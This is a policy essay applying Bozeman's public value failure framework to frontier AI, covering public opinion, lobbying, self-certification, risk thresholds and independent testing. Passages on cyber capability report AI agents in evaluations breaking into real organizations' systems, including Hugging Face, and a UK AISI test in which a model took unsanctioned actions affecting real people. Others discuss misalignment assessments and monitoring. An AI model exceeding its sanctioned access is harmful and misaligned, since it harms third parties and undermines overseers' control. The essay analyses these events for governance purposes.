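In June 2019 the researchers recruited 1,460 American adults online and randomly assigned each of them one of eight short descriptions. Four described a local child welfare agency that uses an algorithm to predict a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The other four described a court that uses an algorithm to predict whether a defendant will fail to show up for trial, and uses that prediction in deciding whether to release the person without bail. In each set, one description mentioned no problem and served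 as the control. The other three each mentioned one problem: the algorithm was biased, officials did not know how it reached its recommendations, or people lost contact with a human official.

Respondents then rated how they felt about the government's use of the algorithm, how much they trusted its decisions, and how it would change the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10. They also rated how much it would affect them personally on a seven-point scale. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference from the control group beyond random variation comes from the problem described.

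| Drop in average rating, compared with the control | Feelings | Trust | Quality of services | Personal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased algorithm | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 0.26 |
| Opaque algorithm | 1.09 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| No human contact | 0.78 | 0.41 (not significant) | 0.73 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means that the drop could plausibly be due to chance, by the usual 5 percent standard. Bias lowered ratings by up to about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. At that upper end, the average person who read about bias gave a lower rating than roughly 62 percent of the control group. Schiff and colleagues summarize the effect of opacity as about a quarter of a standard deviation, but their detailed estimates run from 0.16 to 0.21, closer to a fifth.

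The loss of human contact had the weakest effect, and the drop was statistically significant only for feelings. Schiff and colleagues had partly expected this, because some people value a caseworker who listens, but others may prefer a machine to an official who plays favorites.

They also predicted that people would mind the failures more when children were involved, and that conservatives would mind them less in the court case. The results supported neither prediction, although splitting the sample made small differences hard to detect. Conservatives initially viewed the algorithms more favorably than liberals did, but bias and opacity lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. This result is the most useful for Bozeman's purposes because it is roughly what one would expect if fairness is a public value and support for the algorithm is only an opinion.

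The ranking of the values is less certain. On feelings, the estimates for bias and opacity are about 0.4 points apart, and each has a standard error of nearly 0.4, so their order could easily be chance. The respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. The experiment shows that people dislike bias, as one would expect, but it does not measure how much accuracy or money they would give up to avoid it.

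Schiff and colleagues call public opinion arguably the most important arbiter of whether a public value failure has occurred, whereas Bozeman considers it too volatile for that role. Their experimental design partly addresses his concern by separating people's reactions to a specific wrong from their general mood about AI.

This research concerns government agencies' use of AI and contains no findings about frontier AI companies, but researchers could apply its method to them. An equivalent experiment might describe a developer that releases a model before testing is finished, or one that conceals a failed test, and compare people's reactions with those of a control group.

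### The first criterion

Bozeman's first criterion, values articulation and aggregation, covers failures to bring what people value into decisions. Articulation means that people can express their core values and make them heard. Aggregation means that some process, usually a political one, combines those values into a decision. According to Bozeman's 2007 book, a society may lack the means to voice its values, or the process that combines them may distort the result.

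His example from the 1950s Congress is a failure of aggregation. Supporters of civil rights had made their position clear, but committee chairs, who held their posts through seniority gained in safe seats, could stop a bill before the rest of Congress voted on it.

Bozeman and Johnson's "public sphere" criterion concerns the open discussion that comes before that. They treat the discussion itself as a public value, and the places that host it, such as a town hall or a website, as institutions that make it possible. So a privately owned newspaper would breach the value by shutting out or distorting the discussion, but not simply by being private.

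Bozeman did not apply either criterion to frontier AI companies, so what follows is an inference from the definitions.

### Is there a shared value about frontier AI?

The best candidate for the first part of the test is the view that government should ensure AI stays under human control. In September 2026, about eight in ten American adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

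The public also broadly agrees about the pace of AI development. In the same poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent said too slowly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same result from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 63 percent said too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, but this option seems to have drawn people away from "about right" and hardly reduced the majority who said "too quickly".

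Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans favor more regulation of AI and 12 percent favor less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, so a reader might discount its numbers a little, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) as well as Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also found that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little.

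Poll results can shift quickly even when public values are stable, as Pew's figures on trust suggest. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. The White House changed hands in between, and the likeliest explanation is that people were rating the administration. Question wording also affects results. A 2025 Pew survey found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while the 2026 AI Index puts the figure at 31 percent, the lowest of the countries surveyed, according to the technology news site dev.ua.

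Other answers have moved more slowly. The share of Americans who lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026, although the parties, which had been level, are now 12 points apart. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and half were by June 2025. A rise that large over about four years is more than a passing mood, but the drug safety laws have lasted for decades. The polls therefore support the general value of human control better than they support any particular rule, as do the older laws on dangerous products.

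Agreement is weaker outside the United States. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and found more pessimism, at least about work (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These results are compatible because someone can enjoy a chatbot while fearing that it will eliminate a relative's job. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people.

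People also disagree about who should regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that a median of 53 percent of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Trust in one's own government to do so ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. A year later, respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the European Union or the United States, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

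Bozeman defines public values by what a society agrees on, so a country can have a consensus even if the world does not. But people in Lahore or Nairobi use models that companies build in California, and unlike the people in Bozeman's American examples, they cannot vote for the American officials who regulate those companies. They can bring their values into decisions about frontier AI only through diplomacy and their own government's power over what may be sold locally.

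### How agreement can get lost

Of the mechanisms that might thwart this value, critics mention money first. Meta disclosed spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. OpenAI spent about $1.8 million, nearly seven times its total for 2023. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with commitments of more than $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light national rules over differing state ones, and the first politician it announced it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety.

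Distortion from spending on this scale is plausible because the two sides have different amounts at stake. A few firms stand to gain or lose billions from a single bill. Most voters want more regulation, but Navigator Research found that they still rank AI below inflation and the economy. A legislator who sides with the companies will probably lose few votes over it, whereas one who sponsors a strict bill may face a well-funded opponent. Even if the money never changes an election result, other legislators can see what happened to Bores and avoid the subject. The spending does not prove distortion, though, because lobbying is also a way of voicing values, and companies know things that legislators need to hear.

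The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the fall, leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted, arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Some companies were closer to majority opinion than the president was in that dispute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that industry money explains everything.

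The party system may obstruct voters at least as much. Elections combine people's values on an issue only if the choices on the ballot differ on that issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Someone who wants AI to slow down has no obvious party to vote for, so an election may not reflect that view.

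Another possible mechanism is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

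Preemption can be a good way to aggregate public values, since a national majority may reasonably prefer one rule to fifty. Whether it thwarts a public value depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The House bill would have removed the decisions that states had already reached without setting a federal standard for frontier AI to replace them.

### When companies do the asking

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The public's rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and the company later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to its commercial models' rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people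 in several countries to judge sample answers and compared their judgments with its published specification for model behavior. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and declined others.

These consultations help the public articulate its values. Participants raised points the companies had not thought of, and some of these changed the products. But the companies controlled how these values were aggregated. They chose the questions, picked the participants and decided which answers to accept, and participants could not appeal if the companies rejected their proposals.

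The choice of questions limits the exercise even more. In their consultations, both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but neither asked whether to build the next model or how soon, the questions on which the polls show the clearest majorities.

Wa Nkongolo describes public constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies and other public bodies, rather than developers alone, would draft the high-level principles that AI systems must follow. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could consider the pace of AI development without answering to the developer, but it would still need a legislature to make its conclusions binding.

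### Is the public sphere in trouble?

Public discussion of AI companies also takes place partly through their own products. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60 percent of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 13 percent get news from chatbots. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Voters may therefore learn about AI policy from the products of companies with an interest in it.

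That is a risk to Bozeman and Johnson's public sphere, but not yet evidence of a failure. These surveys measure how many people use the tools, not whether the answers are slanted. Public discussion of AI also looks open and fairly loud. In the Annenberg survey, 78 percent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's London offices in February 2026, and data centers became an issue in major races before the midterm elections. On present evidence, frontier AI does not meet the public sphere criterion for failure. That would change if a widely used model were shown to systematically favor its maker's position on regulation while people had few other places to turn.

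### Where the mechanisms work

For this criterion, the third part of the test comes down to whether other institutions turn these concerns into decisions. Several do.

California is the best American example because the process was so visible. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, over strong opposition from much of the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published their advice in 2025. That September he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York enacted a similar law, sponsored by Bores, in December. Critics can call the California outcome dilution, because the law is weaker than the vetoed bill, while defenders can call it deliberation. In either case, the legislature took up a widespread concern and produced a binding rule within about two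 years.

Other states also adopted AI measures. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 across 38 states in 2025, though most dealt with matters such as deepfakes or government use, and few applied to frontier developers. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is also relevant, because almost every senator of both parties rejected a provision that large technology companies had favored once it came to a separate vote.

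The European Union's AI Act shows the same thing on a larger scale. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before chatbots were popular. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the European Parliament pressed for rules on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, partly to protect young European AI companies. Lobbying influenced the final text, which kept the rules in a lighter form, and Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

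### A verdict on the first criterion

The European Union does not meet this criterion for public value failure. People voiced a concern, and elected bodies debated it and passed a law. Many Europeans may think the law is too weak or too strict, but that does not mean the process failed.

The United States partly meets the test for public value failure. Agreement that AI should stay under human control is broad and crosses party lines, but it is too recent to count as a settled public value in Bozeman's sense unless one adds the older body of product safety law. There are plausible explanations for how this value is kept out of federal decisions. The lack of a clear choice between the parties is better supported by evidence than the influence of money, whose effect on particular votes nobody has measured. The claim of failure falls short on the third part of the test, because state laws already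 apply to some of the most important developers, so the value is at least partly provided.

The American case therefore depends on preemption. If Congress or the courts struck down the state laws and no federal rule replaced them, the same evidence would meet all three parts of the test. If a federal law overrode the state laws but secured human control at least as well, the test would not be met.

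## Imperfect monopolies: private firms in roles reserved for government

Companies decide which frontier AI models to release, how much testing is enough and how much danger is acceptable, while legislatures debate the rules. Bozeman's second criterion concerns whether private parties should make these decisions at all.

An imperfect monopoly exists when private parties provide something that a society believes only government should provide. Valdivia (2011) applied Bozeman's criteria to American patent policy in *Equity Considerations in the Assessment of The Bayh-Dole Act* and described this failure as private parties exercising rights that belong exclusively to government, such as speaking for the whole society or making rules to protect the public.

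Competition can reduce a dominant firm's market power, but it doesn't solve the problem of private firms holding roles reserved for government. If a mining company owns the only grocery in a town, a second grocery will bring prices down. If the company also runs the town's criminal court, a second company's court will make matters worse, even if both courts are cheap and fair. Similarly, splitting a frontier developer into four firms might reduce its market power, but it would leave four private firms making any decisions that ought to be public.

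The government can hold such a monopoly without doing all the work itself. Bozeman and Sarewitz give the example of clinical trials, which drug companies and university researchers run. The authority to protect the volunteers belongs to government, and Bozeman and Sarewitz warn of a public value failure when officials use little or none of it. For example, a researcher may not tell the volunteers about a financial interest in the drug. The volunteers then cannot judge the risks properly, so their consent is not informed, and someone who profits from the trial has in effect decided how much danger they will face.

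Valdivia extends the idea to patents on federally funded research. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small businesses keep these patents, but federal agencies may license a patent to others if, for instance, its owner fails to develop the invention. By 2011 the National Institutes of Health had received and rejected three petitions to use this power, two of them about the prices of an HIV drug and a glaucoma drug. Valdivia counts this as a public value failure, which is debatable because legal scholars disagree about whether Congress meant the power to control prices. The case still shows that a government can leave a function to private firms by not using a power it already has.

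### An argument in three premises

Bozeman and Sarewitz did not apply the criterion to frontier AI companies. An argument that does so, inferred from their definition, has three premises:

1. Some functions should belong to government alone.
2. Frontier AI companies now perform them.
3. Government has let this happen.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise for some functions, such as criminal trials and treaties. But all three premises have to hold for the same function, so the argument fails if "them" changes meaning between premises. If a critic defends the first premise by talking about war and the second by talking about product launches, nothing follows about either.

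Three functions could plausibly be reserved for government: certifying that a system is safe enough to release, deciding what risk a whole population must bear, and holding powerful offensive cyber capability.

### The atomic energy monopoly

The US government once had a clear monopoly over a dangerous new technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran some of those plants, but only as contractors. No private firm could build a nuclear power station of its own.

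The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed the monopoly by allowing companies to build and own reactors under licenses from the commission. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until 1964, and it has never let private firms own nuclear weapons.

The comparison with atomic energy weakens arguments on both sides of the AI debate. It counts against critics of the companies because it shows that danger alone does not reserve a technology to government. Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly by statute, then gave up part of that monopoly by another statute. No American law has ever reserved frontier AI to government, so its private developers have not entered a field that was legally closed to them.

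But the comparison also counts against the companies, because after 1954 the government kept three functions that closely resemble the three AI candidates. Officials still decided whether a reactor could operate. In 1957 Congress capped the damages that the industry would owe after an accident and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of private insurance, an open political decision about who would bear the risk. The government also kept the weapons. Private ownership of reactors was acceptable partly because the state retained these functions.

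Like uranium, some inputs to AI are scarce enough to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use control list has between 6 and 59.

### Certifying that a model is safe enough to release

American law does not generally reserve safety certification for government. Carmakers certify their own cars, and private laboratories test many electrical appliances. In most of these industries, though, a public authority can overrule the private judgment. The federal road safety agency, for example, can order a recall of a car that its maker has certified. Law and settled opinion therefore support only the narrower claim that companies may certify their products but government should be able to overrule them.

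Frontier developers judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. The report rates the overall risk as low and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the assessment.

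METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

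The reason for METR's agreement matters more than the agreement. Its reasoning is like that of an inspector who passes a truck with doubtful brakes because the engine is too weak to reach a dangerous speed. The truck is safe only until someone fits a more powerful engine, and AI developers release more capable models every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The public got a frank assessment because the company chose to allow it.

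METR's other reviews had mixed results. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That motive is reasonable,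 and the redactions were arguably a safety measure, but they left readers unable to check the conclusions.

None of these findings obliged Anthropic to change anything. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison to bank supervisors fails here, because they work for an agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot remove them.

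Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The state AI laws in California and New York do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

### Deciding what risk a whole population must bear

Certifying a product means checking it against a standard. Deciding how strict the standard should be is a separate function that has to come first. An aircraft maker can do much of its own testing, but it does not decide what crash rate is acceptable for airliners.

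Individuals can consent to risks themselves, as informed volunteers in clinical trials do, but a whole population can consent only through its political institutions. Government does not need to approve every risk that one person imposes on another. Nobody votes on a new warehouse that puts more trucks on the road, because the added danger is small and courts can compensate anyone who gets hurt. The danger of a catastrophe is not small, and courts could not compensate all the victims if the damages were many times what the responsible company is worth.

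For risks of that size, the evidence of a settled public value is strong. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, set a goal that a nuclear plant accident should add no more than a tenth of one percent to nearby residents' risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Belfield notes that regulators also require advance approval for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. In all these precedents, which come from different agencies and decades, private parties may run large risks only within limits that public bodies set.

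Frontier developers mostly set their own limits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to stronger precautions when its models reach certain thresholds. The company's August report lists new versions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise them, since its models had outgrown some of the older tests. Still, it set the thresholds, revised them and judged whether its models had reached them.

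Anthropic also raised two of its risk ratings between its two risk reports, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. So for most of a year the public may have faced a somewhat greater risk than the company realized, and no American regulator was responsible for detecting it.

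Amodei has said that he should not be making such decisions. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a November 2025 CBS interview with Anderson Cooper in which Amodei objected to "these decisions being made by a few companies, by a few people." When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one."

Amodei's words are useful evidence for the second premise, because an executive has little reason to exaggerate his own lack of authority. They are weaker evidence for the first, since one chief executive's discomfort does not establish a social consensus. Some critics also doubt his motives, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic that month of frightening legislators into rules that would suppress open-source models. Even if LeCun was right, Amodei's description of who makes the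 decisions could still be accurate.

The third premise is also largely true in the United States. Rogelberg reported in February 2026 that there were no federal rules on AI safety. The California and New York laws let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU is only partly different. Under its code of practice for the most advanced models, developers are also expected to write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission then supervises them.

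Companies that ask for regulation may also try to write it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic and doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Holding offensive cyber capability

Breaking into other people's computers is a crime for private parties in the United States. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, exempts authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The government has therefore fairly clearly reserved the *use* of this capability for itself.

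Possession of tools for breaking into computer systems is harder to reserve for government than possession of nuclear warheads, which have no comparable peaceful use. Security companies have kept collections of these tools for decades, and their customers pay them to attack systems and report the weaknesses. Finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same skill whether the finder intends to repair it or exploit it, so a law that reserved the skill for government would also take it away from the defenders.

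Frontier AI puts the ability to break into computer systems in private hands on a new scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported four cases involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

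These were accidents during tests, so they resemble a laboratory escape more than a private war. They are evidence of poor containment, and existing laws on negligence and computer crime may well cover them. They do not show that either company had taken over a government function.

The argument about access is stronger. The models in these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Developers therefore hold more dangerous versions than the ones they sell, and they largely decide who may use them. Arms makers also hold dangerous weapons, but governments decide whom they may sell to. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the offensive abilities of today's models are of "national strategic consequence". If that is right, it is odd for a company's sales or research staff to decide alone who may use them. But this is an argument that the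 law should reserve this decision for government, which neither law nor settled opinion has yet done.

### Do governments know enough to do better?

Officials may lack the knowledge for these jobs. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to make complicated decisions well, and that early rules can miss the real dangers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, one of the most capable government bodies in the field, had a serious accident of its own. In 2026 it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

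The accident weakens any claim that government testers are naturally more careful. But private testers had similar accidents, so it is not a reason to leave the job to companies. The institute published its own account of the accident and changed its practice.

A regulator also does not need to know as much as the firms it oversees, because it can make them supply the evidence. Operators of nuclear plants must submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe, and Belfield proposes the same for large AI training runs. Expertise matters least in deciding how much risk to accept, because engineers can estimate the probability of an accident, but that estimate cannot determine whether the benefits are worth the risk.

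### Would a state monopoly be more dangerous?

Giving these functions to government might concentrate power that is better dispersed. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) illustrates this with the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Advanced AI could also automate policing, propaganda and military work, which would make a coup easier for whoever controlled it.

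Bostrom adds that a nationalized American project would shut out about 96 percent of the world's people. He compares it with today's share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96 for the project, even if all Americans shared in it equally, and roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

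This is a strong objection to state ownership of frontier AI, but the imperfect monopoly argument does not require state ownership. Bostrom's own proposal leaves AI development with companies that people around the world can invest in, and lets the host government block unsafe products or halt development of more advanced models. The 1954 act divided roles between companies and government in much the same way.

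A government that can block releases might use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Amodei would confine the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protections against political favoritism. These limits would help, but they depend on courts and officials who respect them.

### Other industries certify themselves

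Many industries rely on private certification, so AI companies could reasonably ask for it too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single central regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

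Aviation shows both why this can work and how it can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work, and flying became extremely safe. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the agency had understood too little of what Boeing was certifying. Congress tightened the system in 2020. Even when the arrangement failed, the agency still had the power to ground the plane, and it did so three days after the second crash.

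The objection therefore succeeds against the view that officials must test every model themselves, but it does not justify the present American arrangement, in which companies certify themselves and nobody has clear authority to overrule them. Ball's plan would fill that gap only for developers that chose to join.

### Verdicts on the three functions

Private certification that an AI system is safe enough to release is not an imperfect monopoly, because neither law nor settled opinion reserves that work for government. There is a stronger case that the final decision on safety belongs to government, since public authorities make it in most industries where a faulty product can kill many people. Judged on that decision alone, the United States partly meets the criterion, and the European Union does not, as long as the Commission is willing to use its powers.

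Deciding what risk a whole population must bear is the strongest case of imperfect monopoly. The United States meets the criterion because public bodies have set the limits for comparable dangers for decades, but AI developers now set their own and no federal rule replaces their judgment. The main weakness is that the consensus on government limits comes from reactors, rockets and pathogens, so someone who thinks AI poses no catastrophic risk can reject the comparison. The European Union meets the criterion only in part, because developers there propose the limits under public supervision.

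**Holding powerful offensive cyber capability.** This does not meet the criterion for an imperfect monopoly. The law reserves the use of this capability for government but has long tolerated private possession, and the break-ins of 2026 were failures of containment. The criterion would be met if a company attacked a target on its own authority, or if Congress reserved decisions about access for government and then let developers keep making them.

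## Scarce providers and hoarded benefits

An imperfect monopoly concerns who performs a function, while scarcity of providers and benefit hoarding concern what people end up with. The last two are easy to confuse because both leave people without something they should have. Scarcity of providers means nobody is available to supply it, as in a village with no doctor. Benefit hoarding means someone supplies it but a few people capture the benefit, as when a village's doctor treats only the mayor's friends.

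### Satellites and sterile seeds

Bozeman and Sarewitz illustrate scarcity with Landsat, the satellite program whose images became too expensive for many scientists after privatization. The program returned to public hands in 1992, but the government still charged $475 to $600 a scene for images from Landsat 7, launched in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Landsat* describes the later policy of giving all the data away. Having a provider is therefore not enough if the people who need the service can't afford it.

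Their example of hoarding is the "terminator gene". In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. Farmers who had always saved part of the harvest for planting would have had to buy new seed every year. The company would have captured a benefit that farmers had been getting for free, using an invention that public money had helped pay for, even though neither seed nor sellers would have been scarce. After protests, Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to commercialize the technology. The case therefore shows a threat of hoarding rather than an actual failure, a distinction that also matters for AI.

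The judgments about AI here are inferences from these two cases and from Bozeman's definitions.

### Who tests the models independently?

Independent testing is the clearest candidate for a scarcity of providers. Americans are used to having someone other than the manufacturer check dangerous products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives the example of the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the government's AI testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One committee's vote cannot establish a public value, but together with the older safety laws it is fair evidence that both parties want such testing.

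ABC News reports that the center gets only $10 million a year and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope that the connection will bring the center more money.

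The House bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed.

Britain spends far more. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing facilities. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News).

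Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on servers and data centers. That is roughly $10 million an hour, so the American center's annual budget would cover about one hour of it, and the British institute's less than nine. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Alphabet's data centers do much besides train AI models, and inspectors never need to spend as much as the industry they inspect. It matters more whether the testers have enough skilled people, access and independence to reach a reliable answer.

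Private evaluators particularly lack access. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper on open-source AI, describes a four-level scale from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit. Level 1 is limited outside testing with constrained access, and level 4 would be rigorous enough to support a treaty. Most private audits today are at level 1. A company may monitor auditors and can revoke their access. Often the auditors cannot tell whether they are testing the version customers use.

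The British institute is better placed, and it tests the most powerful models before release. This also helps Americans, since a model that can help someone build a weapon in Britain can do the same in the United States. But the institute cannot order an American company to cooperate or to delay a release in the United States. Independent testing has providers, but the United States has stepped back from its share of the work, as it once did with Landsat, and the public now depends on nonprofits, a foreign government and the companies' consent.

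### How this differs from an underprovided public good

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) present an economic model of the market for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and governments use to compare AI models. In their account, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models, because every leading model gets easy questions right and impossible ones wrong. As AI models improve, old questions stop distinguishing between them. Questions also lose value when they leak into the training data. Testers must then write harder ones, which only a few experts can do, so the cost of keeping a test useful keeps rising.

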